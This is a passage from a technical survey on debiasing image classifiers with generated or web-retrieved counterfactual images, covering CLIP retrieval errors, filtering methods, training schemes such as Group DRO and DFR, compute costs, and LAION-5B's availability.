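CLIP gives each picture a single score for the whole query. A clear picture of a duck on a lake can therefore outrank a dim picture of a duck among trees, even when the query mentions a forest. CLIP also learns to associate objects with their usual surroundings during training, which makes this more likely.

*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) traces these associations to CLIP's training objective. It measures how strongly an object x and a scene z go together by their pointwise mutual information:

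PMI(x, z) = log [P(x, z) / (P(x) · P(z))].

The value is zero if the two are independent and positive if they occur together more often than chance. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds appear on water 3.7 times as often as they would by chance, and on land only 0.07 times as often. The more often an object and a scene occur together, the more strongly training pulls pictures of the scene towards the text for the object. A picture of open water becomes somewhat similar to the word "waterbird" even if it shows no bird. In a search for "a waterbird in a forest", the word "waterbird" therefore raises the ranking of pictures with water.

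The same paper offers some evidence from photographs of people. On a gender-balanced subset of COCO, the difference in CLIP's accuracy between women and men correlates with how strongly each gender is associated with the surroundings. The paper finds similar associations in COCO and LAION-2B. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) groups pictures by background and lists the classes that CLIP most often predicts for each. Railway tracks, for example, lead CLIP to predict trains.

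Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, measured the effect on retrieval, though with pictures as queries and captions as results. They erased one kind of object from photographs, such as a frisbee that two dogs were playing with, and filled in the gap. They then used CLIP to retrieve captions for the edited pictures, and counted a caption as correct if it mentioned something still in the picture and nothing that they had erased. On MS-COCO, CLIP's top-ranked caption was correct 58.6% of the time. Some of the errors may have other causes, including visible traces of the erased object.

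Fine-tuning CLIP on ordinary MS-COCO pictures raised the score only to 59.8%, while adding 45,467 edited pictures with matching captions raised it to 70.1%. The two fine-tuned versions did almost equally well on an ordinary test of retrieving pictures from captions, ranking the right picture first for 48.6% and 48.4% of captions. A good score on ordinary retrieval therefore does not show that a model is free of spurious associations. Without fine-tuning, CLIP ranked the right picture first for only 30.1% of captions, and the test used only 5,000 pictures, whereas a web corpus can contain billions.

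These experiments measure related errors, but not how often a search for a waterbird in a forest returns a waterbird on a lake. To measure that, a person would have to label the context of the top results for a range of rare combinations.

### Other errors in CLIP-based search

CLIP often fails to capture which words in a query belong together. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) showed CLIP pictures of two vegetables side by side and tested whether it could name the colour of one. CLIP often chose the colour of the other, although it was almost always right when a picture showed only one vegetable. The paper suggests that CLIP treats both the picture and the text as a "bag of concepts". If so, a mug with a printed rainforest could match "a cup in the amazon forest" about as well as a real cup among trees.

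CLIP can also miss part of a query. In examples from *ContextCLIP* (2022), a search for "A boy in red suit plays in the water" returned no boy in a red suit. The paper presents a competing model, so its examples may not be typical. Gao and colleagues also report that search quality falls as descriptions become more complex, especially when they include several relations such as "on top of".

Adding words to a query does not reliably help. *OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1* (2023) tested CLIP on choosing the picture that fits an ambiguous word. CLIP favoured the more common meaning, sometimes even after the researchers added phrases pointing to the right one. It also favoured pictures containing the query's words as text. For "blue mood", its top choice was an image of the word "blue" on a blue background. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) finds that CLIP gives the most weight to the beginning of a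 long text, so a context described at the end may have little influence. Several short queries are probably safer than one long one.

### Refining a search with examples

A person can correct many of these errors by marking good and bad results. Gao and colleagues built AdaVision for this purpose, although their aim was to find pictures that a classifier gets wrong. The user types a description, and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B. The user marks some of them as classified correctly, classified incorrectly or off-topic. The next search combines the description with up to three of the marked pictures that fit it, preferably ones the classifier got wrong:

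q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] · q_i + [sin(λα) / sin α] · q_t.

Here q_t is the vector of the description, q_i is a random mixture of the pictures' vectors, α is the angle between the two, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. When λ is near 0, the search targets pictures like the examples, and when λ is near 1, it targets pictures that match the description. A small classifier trained on the user's marks also moves pictures that look off-topic to the end of the results.

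In a study, 40 participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version limited to text search. Some of these failures came from spurious correlations. For example, a large vision transformer tended to label images of kitchen countertops as microwaves. Fine-tuning the model on 600 of the retrieved images raised its accuracy on new images of the same kinds from 72.6% to 91.2%.

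The same approach could help find counterfactual training images. A user searching for ducks in forests could mark the ducks on lakes as off-topic and use the first few good results as examples. This takes some labour, but it corrects the label and the context at the same time. It depends on the first searches returning at least one good example.

Little work from 2025 or 2026 retrieves web images to balance groups. Recent methods mostly generate images, as Yazdan Parast and colleagues do, or reuse existing training images. Li and colleagues, for instance, identify the majority and minority groups and train a new classifier on a balanced sample of both. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) blurs every training image, splits each class by whether the blur changes the classifier's prediction, and retrains the network, sampling equally often from each part. The rare groups that such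 methods identify could supply example images for a search like AdaVision's.

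## Filtering the images and training on the enlarged set

Generators and search engines return some pictures that do not match the request. A batch for "a waterbird in a forest" may include ducks on lakes and forests with no bird at all. Many methods therefore score the pictures automatically and discard some before training.

### Filtering by CLIP similarity

A common way to filter images is to score each one by its CLIP similarity to a text naming its class. An image labelled "dog" that contains no dog should score low and be removed. Geng and colleagues compared each image with several phrases, such as "a photo of a [class name]", and took the highest similarity. They then kept the top 30% of images in each class, filtering generated and retrieved images separately. At that rate, one would need about 14,400 images to end up with the 4,315 new ones that would balance Waterbirds.

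The filter has to score the context as well as the class, because a filter that checks only the class can keep pictures with the wrong context. It may even score them higher than correct ones, since CLIP associates waterbirds with water. Ranking the pictures separately for each group avoids comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water, but a picture that shows a lake instead of the intended forest can still outrank a correct one.

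Yuan and colleagues did this with two texts, one naming the class and one naming the context. CLIP similarities to the two texts can have different averages and spreads, so they converted each similarity to a percentile rank and averaged the ranks:

score(x) = ½ · [rank_class(x) + rank_context(x)].

Yuan and colleagues then discarded the lowest-scoring 10%, 25% or 50% of the generated images. None of these cut-offs consistently improved accuracy. They measured this on recognising objects in unfamiliar styles and settings, not on their tests of spurious features, so the result may not apply to those tests.

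The ranking itself looked sensible. For "dog" and "cartoon", the eight highest-ranked pictures looked like cartoon dogs, while five of the eight lowest-ranked looked like photographs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that newer generators may make fewer bad pictures, so removing them would help less. Averaging the class and context ranks also lets a high rank on one make up for a low rank on the other. A waterbird on a lake at the 95th percentile for class and the 25th for context averages 60, so it ranks above a waterbird in a forest at the 50th percentile for both. Setting a minimum for each rank would prevent this.

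Geng and colleagues consider CLIP filtering the best current practice, but they found clear errors in it. Three generated pictures of a "flute" that were obviously wrong to a person scored between 0.263 and 0.285, while the cutoff for the top 30% of retrieved pictures was only 0.249. After filtering, the generated pictures had higher CLIP scores on average than the retrieved ones, but classifiers trained on them performed worse. One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so the generator and the filter may share some mistakes.

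### Filtering without losing variety

Strict filtering can also do harm. In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used several methods to select 3 million pictures from a pool of generated ImageNet pictures. They either trained a network from scratch on the selected pictures plus about a million real ones, or fine-tuned a pretrained network on the selected pictures alone. The table shows percent accuracy on real pictures.

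| Selection | ViT, with real images | ResNet-50, with real images | ViT, generated only | ResNet-50, generated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.5 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 73.7 |
| Highest CLIP similarity | 70.9 | 71.0 | 75.2 | 67.6 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 74.0 | 73.3 | 79.4 | 74.8 |

Choosing images by CLIP similarity was worse than choosing them at random in all four cases. Generators already produce too many typical images of each class, and Liu and colleagues found that the images with high CLIP scores were the more typical ones, so the filter narrows the selection further.

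Their own method first compares the real pictures of each class with one another. A real picture counts as typical ("homogeneous") if it is the nearest neighbour of at least one other picture, and as less typical ("heterogeneous") otherwise. The program then scores each generated picture s against a real picture r by

(1 − α) · cos(s, r) − α · cos(a − r, s − r),

where the letters stand for the pictures' feature vectors. The vector a represents the typical look. For a typical r it is the average of all the typical pictures, and for a less typical r it is the nearest typical picture. The first term rewards resemblance to r, and the second rewards differing from r in a direction away from the typical look. The program selects top-scoring pictures for both kinds of real picture, so the less typical ones also get generated counterparts.

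The best value of α depended on the generator. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, resemblance mattered most with an older, weaker generator, and variety mattered more with better generators and larger training sets. This may help explain the mixed evidence on filtering. A strict filter makes sense when many pictures are wrong, but it mainly removes variety when most are right.

Liu and colleagues did not test spurious correlations, where the loss could be larger because rare combinations are atypical by definition. Another problem with using their score for this purpose is that it would usually favor water backgrounds in Waterbirds, because it rewards resemblance to real waterbirds and 95% of those are on water.

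Comparing each generated picture only with real pictures from its own group avoids that problem. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) score each generated picture by averaging its CLIP similarity to its class name and its CLIP similarity to the mean of the group's real pictures. They generate 5,000 pictures per group and keep the highest-scoring 75%. They describe this filtering as essential for removing irrelevant pictures. The comparison with real pictures requires some examples of the rare group, so when they had almost none, they used the class name alone. DDB's pruning doesn't need such examples, but it relies on the biased classifier.

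### Generated images as a new shortcut

Removing every wrong picture would not solve the problem that generated pictures look different from the originals. The table splits the balanced Waterbirds set by source, assuming all 4,315 new images are generated and correct.

| | Original, water | Original, land | Generated, water | Generated, land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 | 3,314 | 0 |
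| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 | 0 | 1,001 |
| Share of waterbirds | 85% | 1.6% | 0% | 100% |

Neither the background nor the source alone predicts the label, since waterbirds make up 23% of the pictures on each background and from each source. But as the earlier example showed, a network that classifies originals by background and generated pictures by the opposite rule is right 97% of the time. The test set contains no generated pictures, so the network classifies every test picture by background and gets every bird in the two rare groups wrong.

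If the only images added were the 1,001 generated waterbirds on land, knowing whether an image was generated or original could help a model predict the bird's class, even without the background. Every generated image would show a waterbird, compared with 23% of the originals.

In *From Fake to Real* (2023), Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer describe this as a bias toward the combination of spurious feature and source. They argue that earlier ways of adding generated images corrected the bias toward the spurious feature but not the bias toward the combination.

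### When training on generated images provably works

A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the two sources apart. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, tested this with 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, made new pictures from the captions. Another network then learned to separate the photographs from the generated pictures almost perfectly, although many of the generated pictures look like photographs to a person. The shortcut is therefore available, but the test does not show how much an ordinary classifier would rely on it.

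The paper's theory concerns classifiers with two classes that learn only from generated pictures. It assumes that the correct label depends on what a picture contains and not on its source. The result then depends on how well the generator covers the real pictures. Suppose that no kind of picture is more than C times as common among real pictures as among generated ones. Then

error on real pictures ≤ C · error on generated pictures.

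If C is 3, a classifier that mislabels 1% of generated pictures mislabels at most 3% of real ones. Odunlami and colleagues prove that in this case the classifier's error falls with the number of training pictures at the same rate as in ordinary training, up to a constant factor.

The guarantee fails if the generator never produces some kinds of real picture. A sufficiently flexible network can then be nearly perfect on generated pictures and wrong on nearly all of the real ones that the generator misses. No number of generated pictures rules this out, even if every missed picture is very similar to a generated one. The Waterbirds shortcut, for example, classifies all 4,315 generated pictures correctly and all 240 originals in the rare groups wrongly. Testing this classifier on more generated pictures of those groups would give 100% accuracy.

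A network can separate two sources perfectly only if they do not overlap, so the near-perfect separation suggests that most real pictures are outside what the generators can produce. To show that such failures are possible with realistic pictures, Odunlami and colleagues trained networks on correctly labelled generated pictures and deliberately mislabelled photographs. They report errors of 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on photographs. If the two kinds of picture had overlapped much, their labels would have conflicted and no network could have fitted both.

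Ordinary training would almost certainly not produce such a network. Odunlami and colleagues also trained 90 different networks on correctly labelled generated pictures, and those with lower error on generated pictures usually had lower error on photographs too. For one generator, the error on generated pictures accounted for 92% of the variation in the error on photographs. One of their theorems partly explains this. If neither the network's output nor the true probability of a label can change quickly between similar pictures, a photograph close enough to a correctly classified generated picture also gets the right label.

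Generated validation images can help compare classifiers, but showing that a classifier works on real images requires real images of the rare groups, which are scarce. With 50 of them, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, which is too large to choose between settings whose accuracies differ only slightly.

### Generating for every group and training in two stages

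The simplest remedy for the shortcut is to generate pictures for the common groups as well. If 1,000 pictures were added to each of the four Waterbirds groups, half of the generated pictures on each background would show waterbirds, so a network would have to use the bird to classify them. But the background would still predict the label for 95% of the originals, no matter how many generated pictures were added. A network that recognised the source could keep using the background for originals. It might also apply what it had learned about birds to both sources, but the group counts don't guarantee this.

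*From Fake to Real* proposes FFR, a method that first trains a network on generated pictures with equal numbers in every group, then fine-tunes it on the real training set. Within each stage all the pictures have the same source, so the source cannot help to predict the label. However, the second stage uses the original, biased data, and Basu and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the whole network on it can bring the bias back unless the settings are carefully tuned.

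Their own method keeps the two stages, but in the second it trains only the last layer and freezes the rest of the network. This stage uses the real images, with equal numbers from each class in every batch. SAGE instead retrains the last layer on generated images.

Basu and colleagues also changed how they make the pictures. Plain Stable Diffusion often painted water behind waterbirds even when the prompt specified land. They therefore fine-tuned a copy of the generator on each group, in three ways:

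- LoRA trains a small set of added weights on pictures from the group.
- DreamBooth also teaches the generator a special word that stands for the group.
- Clustered DreamBooth first divides each group into clusters of similar pictures and fine-tunes a generator on each. Waterbirds gets three clusters per group, because its smallest group has only 56 pictures.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50. UTKFace is a set of face photographs in which the label is gender and the spurious feature is age. In the columns marked 99.9%, one training image in a thousand breaks the correlation.

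| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace | UTKFace, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7 | 29.0 | 47.8 | 31.7 | 74.3 | 31.0 |
| FFR | 69.5 | 57.3 | 68.9 | 22.8 | 67.4 | 55.0 |
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 74.6 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| LoRA | 86.5 | 61.5 | 82.3 | 73.5 | 68.6 | 64.5 |
| DreamBooth | 89.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 57.9 | 66.9 |
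| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 60.5 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 23.5 | 88.9 | 27.2 | 81.6 | 30.5 |

Basu and colleagues got the FFR figures by running its published code themselves, and more tuning might improve them. Their method with plain Stable Diffusion beat FFR by an average of 2.4 points over the three ordinary data sets. They attribute this gain to retraining only the last layer, but the two methods also use different prompts, and Basu and colleagues add a loss that pulls pictures of the same class together. On UTKFace, FFR was 5 points better.

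Fine-tuning the generator made a larger difference on Waterbirds, where DreamBooth raised worst-group accuracy by almost 15 points over plain Stable Diffusion. On UTKFace, a single DreamBooth model per group did worse than plain Stable Diffusion because its pictures covered too narrow a range of ages and faces. Clustering restored some variety and brought the score to 76.0%, only slightly above standard training. On CelebA, the gains came with a drop in average accuracy, from 94.9% with standard training to 88.4% with Clustered DreamBooth.

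When the correlation is 99.9%, the rare groups are too small to fine-tune a generator on. Basu and colleagues instead used the generators fine-tuned on the common groups. For example, they made pictures of blond men with the generator fine-tuned on blond women. Leaving the special word out of the prompt gave more accurate pictures. This worked well on Waterbirds and CelebA, but on UTKFace many of the pictures were irrelevant or unlike the data set, and plain Stable Diffusion did best.

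Retraining the last layer on a balanced subset of the real pictures lowered worst-group accuracy on all three data sets. Balancing cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves only 224 pictures on Waterbirds. The first stage had apparently removed enough of the bias to make the full, unbalanced set more useful.

### Training on agreement between backgrounds

A network can also learn directly to ignore the background. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) makes four new versions of every training picture, each with a different background. One model locates the object, another outlines it, and the inpainting model FLUX.1-Fill replaces everything else according to prompts such as "lake", "mountain" or "forest". The method generates pictures for every group and leaves the object's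 original pixels unchanged.

The network then trains for ten epochs, or passes through the data, without using the labels. In each step, the program takes two versions of each of several pictures, and the network turns every version into a vector z. Training minimises the average of

−log [exp(sim(z_i, z_i′)/τ) / Σ_{n ≠ i} exp(sim(z_i, z_n)/τ)],

where z_i and z_i′ come from the same bird on different backgrounds, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is 0.2. The sum covers all the other vectors in the batch, including z_i′. The loss is small when the two versions of a bird are much more similar to each other than to pictures of other birds. Background features do not help, because the two versions have different backgrounds and other birds may have similar ones. Looking generated does not help either, since all the pictures in this stage have generated backgrounds.

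The network then learns the labels over six epochs. The first two weight all groups equally, and the rest use Group DRO. Without the equal-weight epochs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was about 5 points lower because the network overfitted to difficult images in the rare groups.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs. NICO++ is a set of photographs of objects in different contexts.

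| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 3.4 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 67.1 ± 3.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| DFR | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| DaC | 92.4 ± 0.4 | 78.3 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 3.2 |
| Yadav and colleagues' method | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

On Waterbirds and NICO++, the lead over DFR is far smaller than the variation between runs. On MetaShift, the lead is about 9 points over DFR and about 3 points over DaC, which recombines real images.

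Without the agreement stage, the method scored 89.6% on Waterbirds. Training on the generated versions with Group DRO was thus no better than Group DRO without generated pictures, which is listed at 91.6%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that generated pictures help more when the network learns by comparing them. However, the full method also trains for longer, which may explain some of the 2.9-point gain.

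### Methods that add no images

Group DRO and DFR provide strong baselines on Waterbirds without adding any images. Both need group labels, which record each bird's background as well as its type.

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ),

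where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, each group has a weight q_g, and training minimises the weighted sum of the group losses. After each step, the program updates the weights:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(η · L_h).

Groups with a high loss gain weight. Even when the groups have equal weights, each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts 62 times as much as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land. If the loss is 1.0 for the waterbirds and 0.1 for the landbirds, and η is 0.01, as in Yadav and colleagues' work, the ratio of the waterbirds' group weight to the landbirds' grows by about 0.9% per step. Starting from equal weights, the ratio would reach 90 after 500 steps if the losses stayed the same. But a large network can memorise 56 pictures, which brings their loss close to zero without teaching the network to recognise other waterbirds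 on land. Group DRO therefore depends on regularisation, which limits how closely the network fits its training pictures.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced DFR, the last-layer retraining used in SAGE. It usually relies on group-balanced real pictures from the validation set. The last layer only sets how much weight each feature gets, so DFR's success on Waterbirds indicates that standard training teaches the network to recognise the birds but gives the background too much weight. A few pictures are enough to correct this because the last layer is a small part of the network.

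These methods leave little room for improvement on the usual version of Waterbirds. Added images help more when the rare groups are almost empty. In Basu and colleagues' experiment with the 99.9% correlation, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 23.5%, below standard training's 29.0%, while Clustered DreamBooth reached 84.2%. Pretraining on the generated images and then fine-tuning with Group DRO gave 81.8%, so changing the second stage preserved most of the gain. On CelebA, the same combination reached only 64.4%, compared with 81.8% from training only the last layer on the real images.

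New images also seem to help on MetaShift, given the 9-point lead over DFR. In the version that Luo and colleagues used, some surroundings appear only in the test set, so balancing the existing groups cannot supply them.

Generated images can also help when the training set has no group labels, because the prompt specifies both the class and the context. A balanced set of generated images can then replace the labelled real images that DFR uses, as in the last step of SAGE. If the generator doesn't follow the prompt, the group label is wrong, as when an image generated for "waterbird on land" shows a lake.

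## What generation and retrieval cost

A filter removes some of the pictures that a generator makes or a search returns, so the cost depends on how many candidates it takes to end up with enough usable ones. For n usable pictures,

total cost = F + (n / s) · c,

where s is the share of candidates that survive filtering, c is the cost of one candidate and F is the fixed cost. For generation, most of the expense is usually in c, the computing time for each picture. For retrieval, c is close to zero and most of the expense is in F, the work of making a large collection searchable. If somebody else has already done that work and shares the result, F almost disappears. But retrieval has a limit that generation lacks, because n / s cannot exceed the number of matching pictures in the collection.

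### Generation time

Yuan and colleagues measured about 0.5 seconds per picture for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 30 denoising steps on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU. The model used about 8 GB of the GPU's memory. For PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they made three new versions of each of the 8,977 training pictures. They report that this took about 4 hours, close to the 3.7 hours expected at 0.5 seconds per picture.

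Geng and colleagues report a much slower rate. A million images from the same generator took them about 12 hours on 64 A100s, which are faster GPUs than the A40. That is about 768 GPU-hours, or 2.8 GPU-seconds per image. They used 50 steps, which explains part of the difference. Image size, numerical precision and batch size may explain the rest.

Basu and colleagues kept 75% of their generated pictures, and Geng and colleagues kept 30%. The table applies both rates to the 4,315 new pictures that would balance Waterbirds.

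| Share kept | Pictures to generate | Time at 0.5 s each | Time at 2.8 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,315 | 36 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| 75% | 5,753 | 48 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 30% | 14,383 | 2.0 hours | 11 hours |

All of these times are for a single GPU. At an illustrative rental price of $1 per GPU-hour, the most expensive case would cost $11. Checking each of the 4,315 pictures for five seconds would take a person about six hours, so labour could easily cost more than computing.

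GPU time rises quickly with larger data sets and stricter filters. DomainNet has 410,657 training pictures, and Yuan and colleagues' procedure makes five new versions of each. At half a second per picture, that would take one GPU 285 hours, or almost 12 days. COCO-Counterfactuals kept only 17,410 of 2.45 million candidate pairs, or 0.7%. At the same speed, generating all the candidates would take about 680 GPU hours, or more than two minutes for each pair kept.

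Generation is too slow to run during training, so Yuan and colleagues made the pictures in advance and stored them. On PACS, this took about 4 hours, 20 times as long as 50 epochs of standard training with a ResNet-18, which took about 12 minutes. But the pictures can be reused, and 50 epochs with them took 18 minutes. The same number of epochs took 1.8 hours with ACVC, an older augmentation method that alters the frequencies in each picture as training runs. Even counting generation, the stored pictures take less total time than ACVC by the third training run, and most projects train more often than that, if only to choose settings.

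### Newer and more elaborate generators

The time per picture is roughly

(number of steps) × (network passes per step) × (time per pass).

Classifier-free guidance needs two passes through the network per step. Some recent generators need only about four steps, which would cut a generation time of half a second to less than a tenth of a second if the network were the same size. Other recent generators have much larger networks, which need more memory and more time per pass. FLUX.1-Fill, the inpainting model that Yadav and colleagues used, has 12 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 24 GB, three times the memory that Stable Diffusion 1.5 needs in total. Using a newer model is not always worthwhile, since Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer generators produced worse training data when the prompt was only the class name.

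Editing can take more or less time than generating from text. SDEdit at a strength of 0.75 skips the first quarter of the steps. Some other editing methods begin with inversion, which works backwards from a real picture to the noise that would have produced it. Inversion takes about as many steps as generation, so it roughly doubles the time per picture. Methods that also locate, outline or caption objects need more time and memory to run the models that do this.

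Personalisation adds a fixed amount of training time for each word or generator. DDB learns one word per class, so two for Waterbirds. Basu and colleagues fine-tune one generator for each of the four groups, and their clustered version needs twelve. If each took 15 minutes, twelve would take three hours, longer than generating all 14,383 pictures at the faster rate. DecoupleGen learns new words for each source photograph, so at 15 minutes per photograph, 1,000 photographs would take 250 hours.

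Yuan and colleagues found Textual Inversion so resource-intensive that they tried it only on PACS. There it gave a ResNet-50 an average accuracy of 77.3% on unfamiliar styles, lower than the 83.7% from plain text-to-image generation. Basu and colleagues gained almost 15 points on Waterbirds with DreamBooth, which is stronger evidence for personalisation.

### Generating only for selected pictures

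Generating for fewer training pictures also saves time. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, do this with a method called TADA (Targeted Diffusion Augmentation), which selects the pictures that a network is slow to learn:

1. Train a network for a few epochs.
2. Divide the training pictures into two clusters according to the network's outputs, and select the cluster with the higher average loss.
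3. Make a new version of each selected picture in the same way as SDEdit, using a prompt that names the class.
4. Train on the original pictures and the new versions together.

TADA made one new version of each selected picture, which enlarged the training set by about 30% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Generation therefore took about 30% and 40% as long as it would have for the whole set. The resulting classifiers made fewer errors than those trained with a new version of every picture. They also did better than those trained with the same number of new versions of randomly chosen pictures.

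Simply repeating the selected pictures would be cheaper still, but it also repeats their incidental details. Nguyen and colleagues analyse this in an idealised two-layer network. During one training step, the details ξ of a picture affect part of the network, with weights w, by an amount proportional to

(k / N) · ℓ · ⟨w, ξ⟩² · ‖ξ‖²,

where N is the size of the enlarged training set, k is the number of copies and ℓ is large when the network gets the picture wrong. Five copies make the network learn the same details five times as strongly. Generated versions share the features that identify the class but differ in their details, so k stays at 1 for each set of details. In experiments, repetition worked best with two copies of each selected picture. With generated versions, the best total was five on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, counting the original.

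TADA saves computing by generating new versions of only 30% of the training pictures, even though it makes four of each, or 1.2 new pictures for every picture in the training set. It takes the extra versions from different steps of the same denoising run, so they need little additional computing.

Generation also needs a suitable starting point. When Nguyen and colleagues generated the new pictures from pure noise, the classifier did worse than one trained on the originals alone. TADA can also use other ways of making pictures, such as an editing method called DiffuseMix. On Flowers-102, a dataset of flower species, adding DiffuseMix pictures for the whole training set raised the error rate from 8.6% to 8.9%, while adding them only for the slow-to-learn pictures lowered it to 8.1%.

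Nguyen and colleagues tested ordinary classification, not biased training sets. On Waterbirds, the slow-to-learn pictures would probably include many of the 240 in the rare groups. If TADA selected exactly those 240 and kept their backgrounds, four new versions of each would give 960 pictures. Generating them one at a time, at half a second each, would take eight minutes. Waterbirds would then fall from 85% to 53% of the pictures with water backgrounds and rise from 1.6% to 7% of those with land backgrounds. The correlation would be considerably weaker, but much of it would remain. Balancing the set completely would take about 18 new versions of every rare picture, many more than worked best in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. If the rare groups are empty, there is nothing to select, and at least one part of each new picture has to come from somewhere else.

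### Storing and searching a web collection

Yuan and colleagues compare the 8 GB that Stable Diffusion takes up with the more than 200 TB needed to host LAION-5B for retrieval. The comparison is fair if every image is stored, but a search needs only the links, the captions and the vectors that represent the images. The table uses Schuhmann and colleagues' figures for everything except the images.

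| Stored for 5.85 billion pictures | Size | Average per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | more than 200 TB | about 34 KB |
| CLIP vectors | 9 TB | 1.5 KB |
| Compressed search index | 0.8 TB | 137 bytes |
| Links and captions | 0.8 TB | 137 bytes |

Each CLIP vector has 768 numbers of two bytes each, which accounts for the 9 TB. The vectors for LAION-2B's 2.32 billion pictures take up about 3.6 TB. Once the index exists, the full vectors are no longer needed for searching, so a solid-state drive of about 2 TB can hold everything needed to search LAION-5B. The search program can read the index from the drive without loading it into memory. The documentation of clip-retrieval, the program behind LAION's public search engine, lists the remaining memory use as 4 GB, according to a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

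Searches themselves are fast. In *Text-Guided Synthesis of Artistic Images with Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and Ommer (2022) found the 20 nearest neighbours of a picture among 20 million in about a millisecond. The database company ClickHouse estimates that searching 100 million vectors without an index takes seconds to minutes, which is tolerable for a few dozen queries.

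Looking up the links and captions of search results can take longer than the search itself. The clip-retrieval documentation gives lookup rates of about 1,000 entries per second when the entries are scattered across the drive and a million per second when they are stored in the same order as the index.

### Downloading the matches

Schuhmann and colleagues' download program fetched 100 million pictures in 20 hours, or almost 1,400 per second, on one machine with a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Geng and colleagues' aircraft search must have found at least 460,000 pictures, and downloading that many at this rate would take less than six minutes. Small downloads may run more slowly if many of the pictures are on the same few websites. At 34 KB each, 460,000 pictures take up about 16 GB. Generating the same number at Geng and colleagues' speed would take about 350 GPU-hours.

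Several things reduce the share of results that are usable:

- **Dead links.** If a quarter of the links no longer worked and a filter kept 30% of the rest, the 4,315 pictures for Waterbirds would require 19,200 links instead of 14,400. The extra requests cost almost nothing, but a lost picture of a rare combination may be irreplaceable.
- **Changed pictures.** A link may now lead to a different picture. In 2023, LAION, the non-profit organisation behind LAION-5B, computed a digital fingerprint of each original file, which makes such changes detectable.
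- **Small pictures.** Only 57% of the pictures in LAION-2B are larger than 256 pixels in both dimensions, and only 21% are larger than 512. The first limit is enough for most of the classifiers discussed here, which commonly take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.
- **Watermarks.** Schuhmann and colleagues' detector flagged 6.1% of LAION-2B. If watermarks are more common in the pictures added to one class, they could become a new spurious feature.

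### Making a new collection searchable

If no index exists, someone has to run every picture through CLIP. Schuhmann and colleagues processed 312 pictures per second on an A100 with the larger CLIP model they used for search, and 1,800 per second with a smaller one. Processing all of LAION-5B took a week on 32 A100s, or about 5,400 GPU-hours. Captions take much less GPU time. Geng and colleagues processed two billion of them in about two hours on 100 GPUs, then built the index in 12 hours on 128 processor cores.

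On the same type of GPU, generating one picture at Geng and colleagues' speed takes as long as running about 860 pictures through the larger CLIP model. Processing 10 million pictures with CLIP takes about nine hours on one A100, compared with 11 hours to generate 14,383 candidates for Waterbirds. Processing LAION-5B takes as long as generating seven million pictures. A single project with modest needs could therefore reasonably index a few million pictures, but indexing billions makes sense only if many projects share the result.

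### Which collections remain available

Several of the retrieval experiments described earlier relied on a free public search engine for LAION-5B. The search engine stopped working at the end of 2023. On 19 December that year, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the whole collection the same day.

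LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, with 5.53 billion links and captions. Using fingerprints of known illegal files supplied by child protection organisations and Thiel, LAION removed 2,236 suspect links without opening them. Many were probably dead already. The stricter of the two versions also leaves out most other sexual content. Researchers can download either from Hugging Face after giving their affiliation and agreeing to conditions of use. The collection has no links newer than September 2022, so it cannot supply pictures of anything more recent.

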